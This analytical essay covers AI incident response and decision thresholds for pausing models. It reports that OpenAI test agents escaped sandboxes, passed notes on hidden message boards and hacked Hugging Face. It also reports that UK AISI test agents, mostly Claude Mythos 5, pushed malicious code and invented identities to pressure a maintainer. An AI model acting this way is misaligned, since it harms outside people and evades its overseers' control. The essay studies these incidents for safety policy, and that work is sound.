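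Almost everything about what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI, which California is now suing over the attack. METR could not check it. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. OpenAI's account of what staff knew is still fairly credible because the company volunteered something so unflattering, that its staff had seen the message board and let the test continue.

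### Was it the same model?

The public evidence does not establish that the long-running model OpenAI paused and later restored was the main model in the attack on another company. OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A small number of staff used it, and METR attributes about 95% of the activity to it. All of these details would fit the long-running model.

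But OpenAI has not said the two models are the same. It calls the long-running model "general-purpose" and the other a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI's first announcement of the attack (2026) mentions the long-running model's new safeguards only to say they were switched off during the hacking test. METR may know more, but OpenAI removed some details about how the main model was trained and used from METR's report. If the two models are the same, on 20 July OpenAI reported no serious trouble in internal use from a model that had broken into another company a week earlier.

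OpenAI had seen the long-running model escape its sandbox well before restarting the hacking tests on 7 July, so it knew that training a model to be persistent could produce one that looks for ways out of its sandbox. That warning was relevant even if the tests involved a different model. In *Alpharma*, the court let the Council restrict an antibiotic because of evidence about related ones, and OpenAI had at least as good a reason to be careful with a second persistent model.

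### Claude Mythos 5 and the British test

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Four days later, the UK AI Security Institute began a hacking test that went wrong in a similar way. From 25 to 28 July, agents targeted "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", according to the institute's report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The institute had left the agents connected to the internet with their cyber safeguards off.

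Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

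Earlier signs had varied widely in strength. In April, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox during an exercise. Anthropic had told the model to try, so the escape showed what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do. But the model had then published details of the escape on public websites without being asked. That was weak evidence about Mythos 5, a later model, but it did concern the relevant kind of behaviour.

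OpenAI's announcement was much stronger evidence. By 21 July, anyone who ran hacking tests could read that capable agents with their safeguards off had left a test and attacked a real company. The announcement also cited the institute's own work on how well GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long cyberattacks. The institute's agents didn't need to escape, because they already had internet access. The problem began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it three days later. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is now building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls into its tests. Both measures would have been reasonable on 22 July. Four days is not much time to redesign a government test, but the institute could have postponed it.

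### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Two of the victims were at the attacker's home and six at the local secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the attacker had worried OpenAI's staff eight months earlier.

In June 2025 an automated system flagged conversations in which a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed what to do. Some thought the user might really hurt people and wanted the company to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because its standard for doing so required credible and imminent planning, and it saw none.

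OpenAI's staff had much more to go on than the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off. They could point to a kind of harm, a particular person and that person's own words, but apparently not to a target, a date or signs of preparation. Unlike OpenAI, the police knew that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns that they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have prompted the police to look again, though nobody can say whether they would have found grounds to intervene.

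OpenAI did act by banning the user, but the ban also ended its best chance of learning more. The user opened a second account, which the company found only after the shooting. A developer that bans someone it thinks may be dangerous needs a way to notice if they come back.

Families of the victims have sued OpenAI in Canada and the United States. They allege that it knew of the danger, that its leaders overruled staff who wanted to warn the police, and that its ban protected nobody because the user could easily get around it. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had a zero-tolerance policy for using its tools to assist in violence. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, it said it would consult experts on mental health and behaviour, set up a direct contact with the police, and get better at detecting banned users who return. It also relaxed its standard for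 reporting users, who no longer need to have discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

### The duty to protect

The families' central complaint resembles one that American courts have considered since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

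In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists can have a duty to protect people from their patients. The duty begins when a therapist decides, or by professional standards should have decided, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person, for instance by warning them or calling the police. The defendants argued that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court replied that the therapists in this case had predicted it but had failed to respond adequately.

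Some of OpenAI's staff also predicted violence, but their position differed from a therapist's. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI had never examined its user, and no profession has standards for judging when a violent story told to a chatbot is a plan. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had told the authorities that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if they released him, and he did so within a day of his release. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. California later passed a law that limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. If OpenAI's user named nobody, a court that followed these rules closely would probably side with the company.

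Canada's Supreme Court offered a better way to understand "imminent" in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It held that a professional may disclose what a lawyer's client said in confidence when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. The danger must create a sense of urgency, but the violence may still be some time away. People can spend months planning a mass shooting, so a company that waits to act until an attack is about to happen will miss many of the cases in which the police still have time to intervene.

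There is still a good case for a high bar. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many of them are writing crime fiction or are briefly angry. OpenAI had defended its original decision partly on the grounds that an unnecessary police visit can distress a young person and their family. Such a visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will discuss an attack with it and then carry it out. A review system flags 40 of those 50, along with one in every 100,000 of the other users, or about 5,000 harmless people. Fewer than one report in a hundred would then concern a real attacker. Trained staff could read 5,000 conversations without much trouble, but sending the police to 5,000 homes is much harder to justify.

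A duty to report could make people less safe if it stops them from talking. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study, *Doing Their Duty*, and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. This is only one estimate, and it concerns therapists rather than chatbots. Someone who stops confiding in a chatbot loses less than someone who stops seeing a therapist. Still, the risk is a reason to have a trained person review automatic flags before they go to the police.

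### What each threshold would have required

The three thresholds can be applied to each case using only what somebody knew at the time.

| Case | Dread | Specific foreseeability | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Probably nothing, since a leaked contest entry frightens few people | Pause internal use after the first escape, as OpenAI did | Monitor whole sessions from the first day of internal use |
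| Hugging Face | Perhaps an investigation in late May, if the message board alarmed the team that saw it | Stop the test on 27 June, and keep such tests stopped after 5 July | In late May, cut agents off from the server until somebody could explain the internet access |
| Mythos 5 | Keep all strong hacking models off the internet from the start | Postpone the test, cut internet access or watch the runs live, from 21 July | Isolate or watch such tests from April |
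| Tumbler Ridge | Tell the police in June 2025 | Unclear, because the kind of harm was foreseeable but the victims and the date were not | In June 2025, ask a specialist in violent threats and look for new accounts; tell the police if the concern remains |

Specific foreseeability works better here than its reputation suggests. It would have stopped OpenAI's hacking test two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would have given the British institute four days' notice. It is harder to apply to Tumbler Ridge because, as courts found with the exploding lamp and the hot vat, the answer depends on how broadly the harm is described. OpenAI had to act if the foreseeable harm is "this user may shoot people", but nobody could have foreseen that "this user will attack this school in February". The test suggested for the stove fire was to ask which precaution the developer left out. Here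 it was a call to the police, who don't need a date to start asking questions, so the broader description is better.

Precaution would lead a developer to act earlier than specific foreseeability would in all three cases that concern a model's behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the developer would act about a month earlier, and most of the first steps would impose little burden. Dread would have led to the earliest action on Mythos 5, but only by keeping every strong hacking model off the internet. It would also have led the developer to call the police soonest about Tumbler Ridge, but the developer would have had to report everyone else who wrote about shootings too. Dread helps least with the message board, which looked like an oddity until it became an attack.

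### The trouble with knowing how it ended

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which signs came before a disaster. People in that position systematically overrate how visible the danger was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on judgements about precautions in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered a city that could pay for a bridge operator through the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group decided in advance whether the city should do so. Another was told that the city had gone without the operator and that a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had the same background evidence and were told that the precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%.

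In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. In the second group, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group got the same story as the second, plus a warning about hindsight bias, and judged the city about as harshly. So a sentence reminding readers to be fair to OpenAI's on-call staff will not do much good.

On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning the network, and staff traced it to a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to scan things. The test was an innocent explanation for much of the alarm, but not for agents passing each other notes and using a package server to reach other systems. Even people who later studied the attack closely had not expected its scale. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, describes several separate channels that agents used to communicate, although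 the investigators had at first studied only one.

Hindsight can also make remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company improved the system after studying this incident and knew what to look for, so the system's ability to catch this attack is not much evidence that it will catch the next one.

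This objection weakens some of the judgements in the table more than others. Even without knowing about Hugging Face, 5 July was already a serious incident, because agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own servers. Restarting the tests two days later without finding out why would have been a mistake even if nothing had followed. The judgement about the institute's internet access after 21 July also holds regardless of what followed. The criticism of OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge depends more on the outcome, because if the same conversation had come from somebody who never hurt anyone, not calling the police would have seemed the right decision.

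### The signs that led to nothing

The warning signs in all four cases come from incidents that ended badly, or at least embarrassingly. As with the GPT-4o testers' unease, there is no count of the times when agents left notes for each other, or a user wrote about guns, and nothing happened.

The little that is known suggests that there are many warning signs. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Because the behaviour was familiar, OpenAI's inaction is harder to excuse. But most of the message boards evidently did not lead to an attack, so each one is a weaker sign that an attack is coming. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, most of them unknown outside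 the field.

Readers of the investigators' summary on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about how much this matters in practice. One pointed out that agents on long tasks often drift into unrelated subjects, so a tired employee handling alerts from hundreds of them might not react to one that was trying to open an account somewhere. Another replied that almost any of the July records, read by a knowledgeable person, would have shown an agent cheating, conspiring with others and hacking a company. Both could be right, because a brief alert is weak evidence even when the full record behind it is strong evidence. A developer can therefore use alerts to decide which records to read.

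Researchers could make the missing comparison for AI models. The UK institute has searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour that it failed to notice at the time. If it also counted milder signs, such as agents looking for a way out and giving up, it could calculate how often those signs come before an attack. Researchers can also replay a model's situation, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and change one detail at a time. They can't do that with a person, such as the teenager in British Columbia. OpenAI could at least apply its new reporting rules to the accounts it banned in earlier years and count how many people it would have reported, but finding out what became of them would invade the privacy that the old rules were meant to protect.

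METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The log would be very useful, but a company that investigates only its worst incidents will again collect only signs that came before trouble. It should also investigate a random sample of the incidents that seemed unimportant.

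## How high should the threshold be, given the costs of both errors?

A developer that kept good records of its warning signs could work out how often trouble follows each one. Which signs it should act on would also depend on how bad it would be to act needlessly and how bad it would be to fail to act. Doctors face the same problem with patients who might be ill, and they have a method for calculating an answer.

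### The basic rule

Suppose a developer is thinking of pausing work on a model. Call the cost of the pause C, the loss it would prevent if the danger is real V, and the probability that the danger is real p. If the developer pauses, it loses C whether or not there was any danger. If it carries on, its expected loss is p × V. It should therefore pause when C is less than p × V, or in other words when

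p > C ÷ V

A pause that costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss without the pause is above 1%. Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence is the same rule rearranged. Under it, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

A developer that follows this rule should expect most of its pauses to be needless. If it paused 50 times, each time at a probability of 2%, about one pause would be needed. The 50 pauses would cost $500 million, and that one would save $1 billion.

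*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version, in which the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of treating a sick one. For the pause, the harm is $10 million and the net benefit is $990 million, so the threshold is again 1%.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies in which most doctors said they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%, although the calculated threshold was around 2% or 3%. One likely reason is that doctors count a death from needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5%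 that the doctors gave by instinct.

A manager who has to block a launch may feel the same reluctance, because everyone will know who blocked it but won't see the harm this prevented. The doctors may also have known about drawbacks that the calculation left out, such as crowded clinics. But a developer that sets its threshold by intuition will probably ask for too much evidence before acting.

### Adding a test

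Developers can usually investigate before they decide. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed that when a doctor can test for a disease before treating it, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing, because leaving the cases a test missed untreated would do more harm than the needless treatment it would prevent. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

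A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. A book from National Academies Press gives the example of a patient who, after an exercise test, has a 98% chance of disease if the result is abnormal and a 76% chance if it is normal. A doctor who would treat a patient with a 76% chance of disease has no reason to order the test.

In the calculation, K is the cost of the test, s is the share of real dangers it detects, and f is the share of harmless models it wrongly flags. B is V − C, the net gain from pausing when the danger is real.

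Investigating is better than doing nothing if the gain from the dangers it catches is larger than the cost of the false positives and the test:

p × s × B > (1 − p) × f × C + K

Solving this for p gives the lower threshold:

investigate if p > (fC + K) ÷ (sB + fC)

Pausing at once is better than investigating if the dangers a test would miss cost more than the needless pauses it would avoid, after paying for the test:

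p × (1 − s) × B > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × C − K

which gives the higher threshold:

pause at once if p > ((1 − f)C − K) ÷ ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)C)

Böttcher and Felder derive both formulas, in slightly different notation, in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025). They trace the idea to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

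### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Costs are in units of $100,000, so the $10 million pause costs 100 and the loss it would prevent is 10,000. The investigation costs 5, detects 80% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. In the second column, the possible loss is only 1,000.

| | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate above | 0.19% | 2.1% |
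| Pause above, if no further test is available | 1% | 10% |
| Pause at once, without investigating, above | 4.1% | 31% |

Suppose a developer thinks, before anyone has tried its new model, that there is a 0.1% chance the model has a serious hidden danger. That is too low to justify an investigation. Then a tester says the model seems wrong. This tester feels uneasy five times as often about dangerous models as about harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.

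To combine the two, the developer converts the probability into odds, meaning the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it is not. Then it multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 1 to 999. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.5%. This is between the two thresholds, so the developer should investigate. The expected cost of each choice confirms it:

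| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 |
| Investigate, and pause if the result is positive | About 25 |
| Pause at once | 100 |

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 (80% ÷ 10%) and raises the probability that the model is harmful to about 3.85%. The developer has no further test to run, so the 1% threshold applies and the developer should pause, although the model is still about 96% likely to be harmless. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 (20% ÷ 90%) and lowers the probability of harm to about 0.1%, roughly where it was before the tester spoke.

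The unease did not have to be very informative to justify the investigation, because a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 would have been enough. An immediate pause would have required a ratio of about 43. If the possible loss is only 1,000, the same tester's unease does not oblige the developer to act, because the 0.5% probability of a problem is well below the 2.1% threshold. Reaching that threshold would take a ratio of about 21, which is close to the ratio for the Flemish doctors' gut feelings.

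An investigation can also cost too much to be worthwhile. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of clinics in Burkina Faso, calls the most that is worth spending on a test the "maximal test cost". In the example, this limit is about 69 when the probability is 1%, the point at which a test is most valuable, and about 30 when it is 0.5%. The developer could therefore spend almost six times what it planned and still be right to investigate.

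### What the example takes for granted

The formulas assume that no harm occurs during the investigation, which is reasonable for a model that nobody is using yet but not for one with millions of users. If a fifth of the loss would occur before the results came in, the threshold for pausing at once would fall from 4.1% to about 2.3%, and the threshold for investigating would rise slightly, to 0.24%. The developer would also have a reason to restrict the model in the meantime. At a probability of 0.5%, a temporary measure that halved the harm during the test would be worth up to 5, as much as the test.

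V is the average loss if the danger is real, so it already allows for the chance that a dangerous model never hurts anyone. If the developer also lowered p for that reason, it would count that chance twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors can make a similar mistake when they define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent.

The example also assumes that the tester's unease and the test result are independent evidence. If both were responses to the same odd tone, multiplying the two ratios would exaggerate the danger. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests and acknowledge that real results may be correlated.

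The 80% detection rate is the most doubtful number. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers whether a set of 520 test prompts can show if a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the 520 prompts draws a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. In the worked example, a ratio of 0.77 would lower the probability only from 0.5% to about 0.4%, and the developer would still have a reason to investigate.

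Improving the test helps more than adding prompts, though both help. Kaur considers a team that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. She calculates that one failed attempt by this team provides as much reassurance as about 4,400 of those prompts. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows whether such a team exists for the worst dangers. A developer should still spend its money on tests that give different results for dangerous and acceptable models, rather than on making a weak test longer.

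### Nobody knows the probabilities

An obvious objection is that the 0.1% has no data behind it. Nobody has records of a thousand comparable models, and nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a tester's unease. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of AI catastrophe meaningless for similar reasons.

A developer that releases the model without investigating is acting as if the probability were below 0.19%, even if it refuses to give a number. It would do better to state that assumption so that colleagues can ask the reason for it.

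The developer also doesn't need exact numbers. Suppose it can say only that the initial probability is between 0.05% and 0.5%. After the tester's warning, the range is about 0.25% to 2.5%. That whole range lies between the two thresholds, so the developer should investigate. Its estimate of the loss can be just as rough. At a probability of 0.5%, investigating is the right choice for any loss between about 3,800 and 85,000.

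Sometimes the range of probabilities will cross a threshold. If the investigation left the developer with a probability of between 0.5% and 4%, it should pause if the true figure is at the top of the range and carry on if it is at the bottom. Minimax regret, the rule that favoured treating Hansson's dying lake, can settle the choice. If the developer pauses and the true probability is 0.5%, it does 50 worse than if it had carried on. If it carries on and the true probability is 4%, it does 300 worse than if it had paused. It should therefore pause, because the most it could lose by choosing wrongly is smaller.

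Ranges don't help when people disagree about what to count. In the Burkina Faso study, the threshold for treating a child for malaria was 0.3% if only deaths counted. When the researchers added costs, it rose to 1.1% or 5.4%, depending on how much they thought was worth spending to save a life. For adults, adding costs raised the threshold from 7.1% to 52.5%, even at the higher of the two values for a life. Two honest developers could disagree this much about the same test result. As with any trigger, they should write down C and V before they see the result.

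### Pascal's mugging

The rule goes wrong when the possible loss is enormous. In a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the promised reward until, even multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, it is worth more than the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007.

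A developer could be mugged in the same way. If it values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $10 million pause would then be worthwhile if it had at least a one-in-eight-billion chance of preventing extinction. By that reasoning, anyone could stop a model by describing how it might end the world.

The developer can reply that a story people could tell about any model has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's mind about this one. That is true, but the developer's initial probability may already be above one in eight billion. The developer can add that the pause might also lead to extinction, for instance by letting a more reckless company get ahead. If there is no evidence for either story, they roughly cancel out.

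Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in the 18th century that people treat anything below one in 10,000 as zero. A developer that uses such a cutoff should apply it to the combined risk of all its experiments, because small risks add up. If it ran 10,000 experiments, each with a one in 20,000 chance of disaster, Buffon's cutoff would let it ignore every one of them, yet it would have about a 40% chance of a disaster.

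It seems better to restrict which losses go into the formula. In the Pfizer case, the European court ruled that officials could not ban a product on mere conjecture. A developer could similarly count a catastrophe only if someone can describe how the model would cause it and give evidence for some of the steps. The developer would then miss some dangers that nobody has imagined, but if it tried to guard against every imaginable disaster, it couldn't do anything.

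Many people who worry about AI would say that their probabilities aren't tiny. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade. A 10% risk of extinction is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging, which depends on a tiny probability. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who describes experts as divided between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance of 90% or more.

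But these estimates are for AI as a whole, so a developer can't use them as the probability that one model is dangerous. Even if a 10% risk were spread evenly over 1,000 models, each would carry a risk of 0.01%, far above one in eight billion. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate therefore has reason to question whether anyone should be building such models, whether or not a tester is uneasy.

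### Alarms that people stop answering

In the worked example, the investigation produces about 25 false alarms for every real danger it catches. The formula includes the cost of each needless pause, but assumes that staff take the 26th alarm as seriously as the first.

People who receive many warnings may not act on them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million computer reminders about recommended care over three and a half years. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient rose by five percentage points. The typical clinician accepted about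 a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the separate warnings about drugs.

The clinicians were probably right to dismiss many of these alerts, so the study doesn't show that anyone got hurt. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* comes closer to showing harm. It compared parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

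An AI developer can produce false alarms much faster than a weather service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions will produce 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. If staff in the worked example ignored half of all positive results, the expected saving from investigating would fall from about 25 to about 10.

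This is a good reason to improve alarms, but a weak reason to ignore unease. Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to newly introduced reminders, though they could test only six. Clinicians seem to have responded less because the alerts were numerous and repetitive. A developer can combine repeated alerts about the same behaviour into one, and send staff only the cases that a second automated check flags. Testers' doubts are a smaller problem, since only a few people raise them before each launch. The developer should still tell testers what it found, because those who never hear back may stop reporting.

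### Who pays for a pause

A developer pays for most of a pause itself, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Suppose the company in the example would pay for only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own loss is then 1,000 instead of 10,000, so the right-hand column of the table applies, and the same unease that should have led to an investigation gives the company no selfish reason to act.

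So a company that calculates its threshold honestly but counts only its own money will set it about ten times too high. If the threshold is supposed to describe a duty to other people, V has to include their losses, just as Hand's formula includes the injured person's loss.

The same argument applies to the benefits of a model. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. A pause could therefore cost customers much more than it costs the developer, and C should include their losses. Companies may then be too willing to pause a useful product, as well as too willing to risk other people's safety. But a short pause only delays most of these benefits, whereas a death is permanent. A company will also hear about its customers' losses quickly and in detail, but may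 never hear from people its model has not yet harmed. An outsider, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, should therefore check the company's estimate of V.

### Racing against other developers

Competition raises C, because customers may leave during a pause and not return. It can also lower V, because pausing your own model prevents only part of the harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

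Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares AI developers' choice about whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. All the developers might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slows down alone may lose. Governments reason the same way. In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

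On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about this problem. It says that progress may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the statement as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

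The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Signatories at these companies have an obvious interest in being believed when they say they can't stop the race alone. But they also know most about the pressure, and they were asking for something that could restrict their own companies.

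An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers jointly pause similar work if one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. This would restore most of V, because a rival could no longer release a model with the same abilities a month later. The pause would require a way to check that everyone had stopped, and competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down unless a government is involved.

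A pause by one developer can still prevent harm, especially when the danger is specific to its model. If OpenAI had delayed its flattering version of GPT-4o, no rival would have released that version instead. Pausing a model that can help someone make a pathogen would prevent less, because rivals' models will probably soon be able to do the same.

Pausing alone is not always ruinous either. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra in early September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then revealed a several-week pause in training unreleased models. The two biggest rivals had both slowed down without an agreement, but both had just had embarrassing incidents and neither stopped for long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry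 needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

An investigation costs little even in a race, but competition can still make it not worthwhile. In the example, if competition doubles the cost of a pause to 200, the threshold for investigating rises to 0.32%. If rivals would cause half of the harm anyway, it rises to 0.38%. In either case, the developer should still investigate at 0.5%. If both are true, the threshold rises to 0.65%, and the investigation is no longer worthwhile. The developer would now need a probability of 4% to pause, so even a positive result, which would leave the probability at 3.85%, would not change its decision.

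The reply works if the developer has a less costly option than pausing. Suppose it could add monitoring that costs 20 and prevents half of the remaining harm. It should do so at any probability above 0.8%, and a positive result would raise the probability well above that. With this option available, the threshold for investigating falls to 0.35%, so the unease is once more enough to justify investigating, even during a race. The developer can also tell its rivals what it found. If they have the same problem and fix it, the investigation prevents harm that the developer could not have prevented by pausing.
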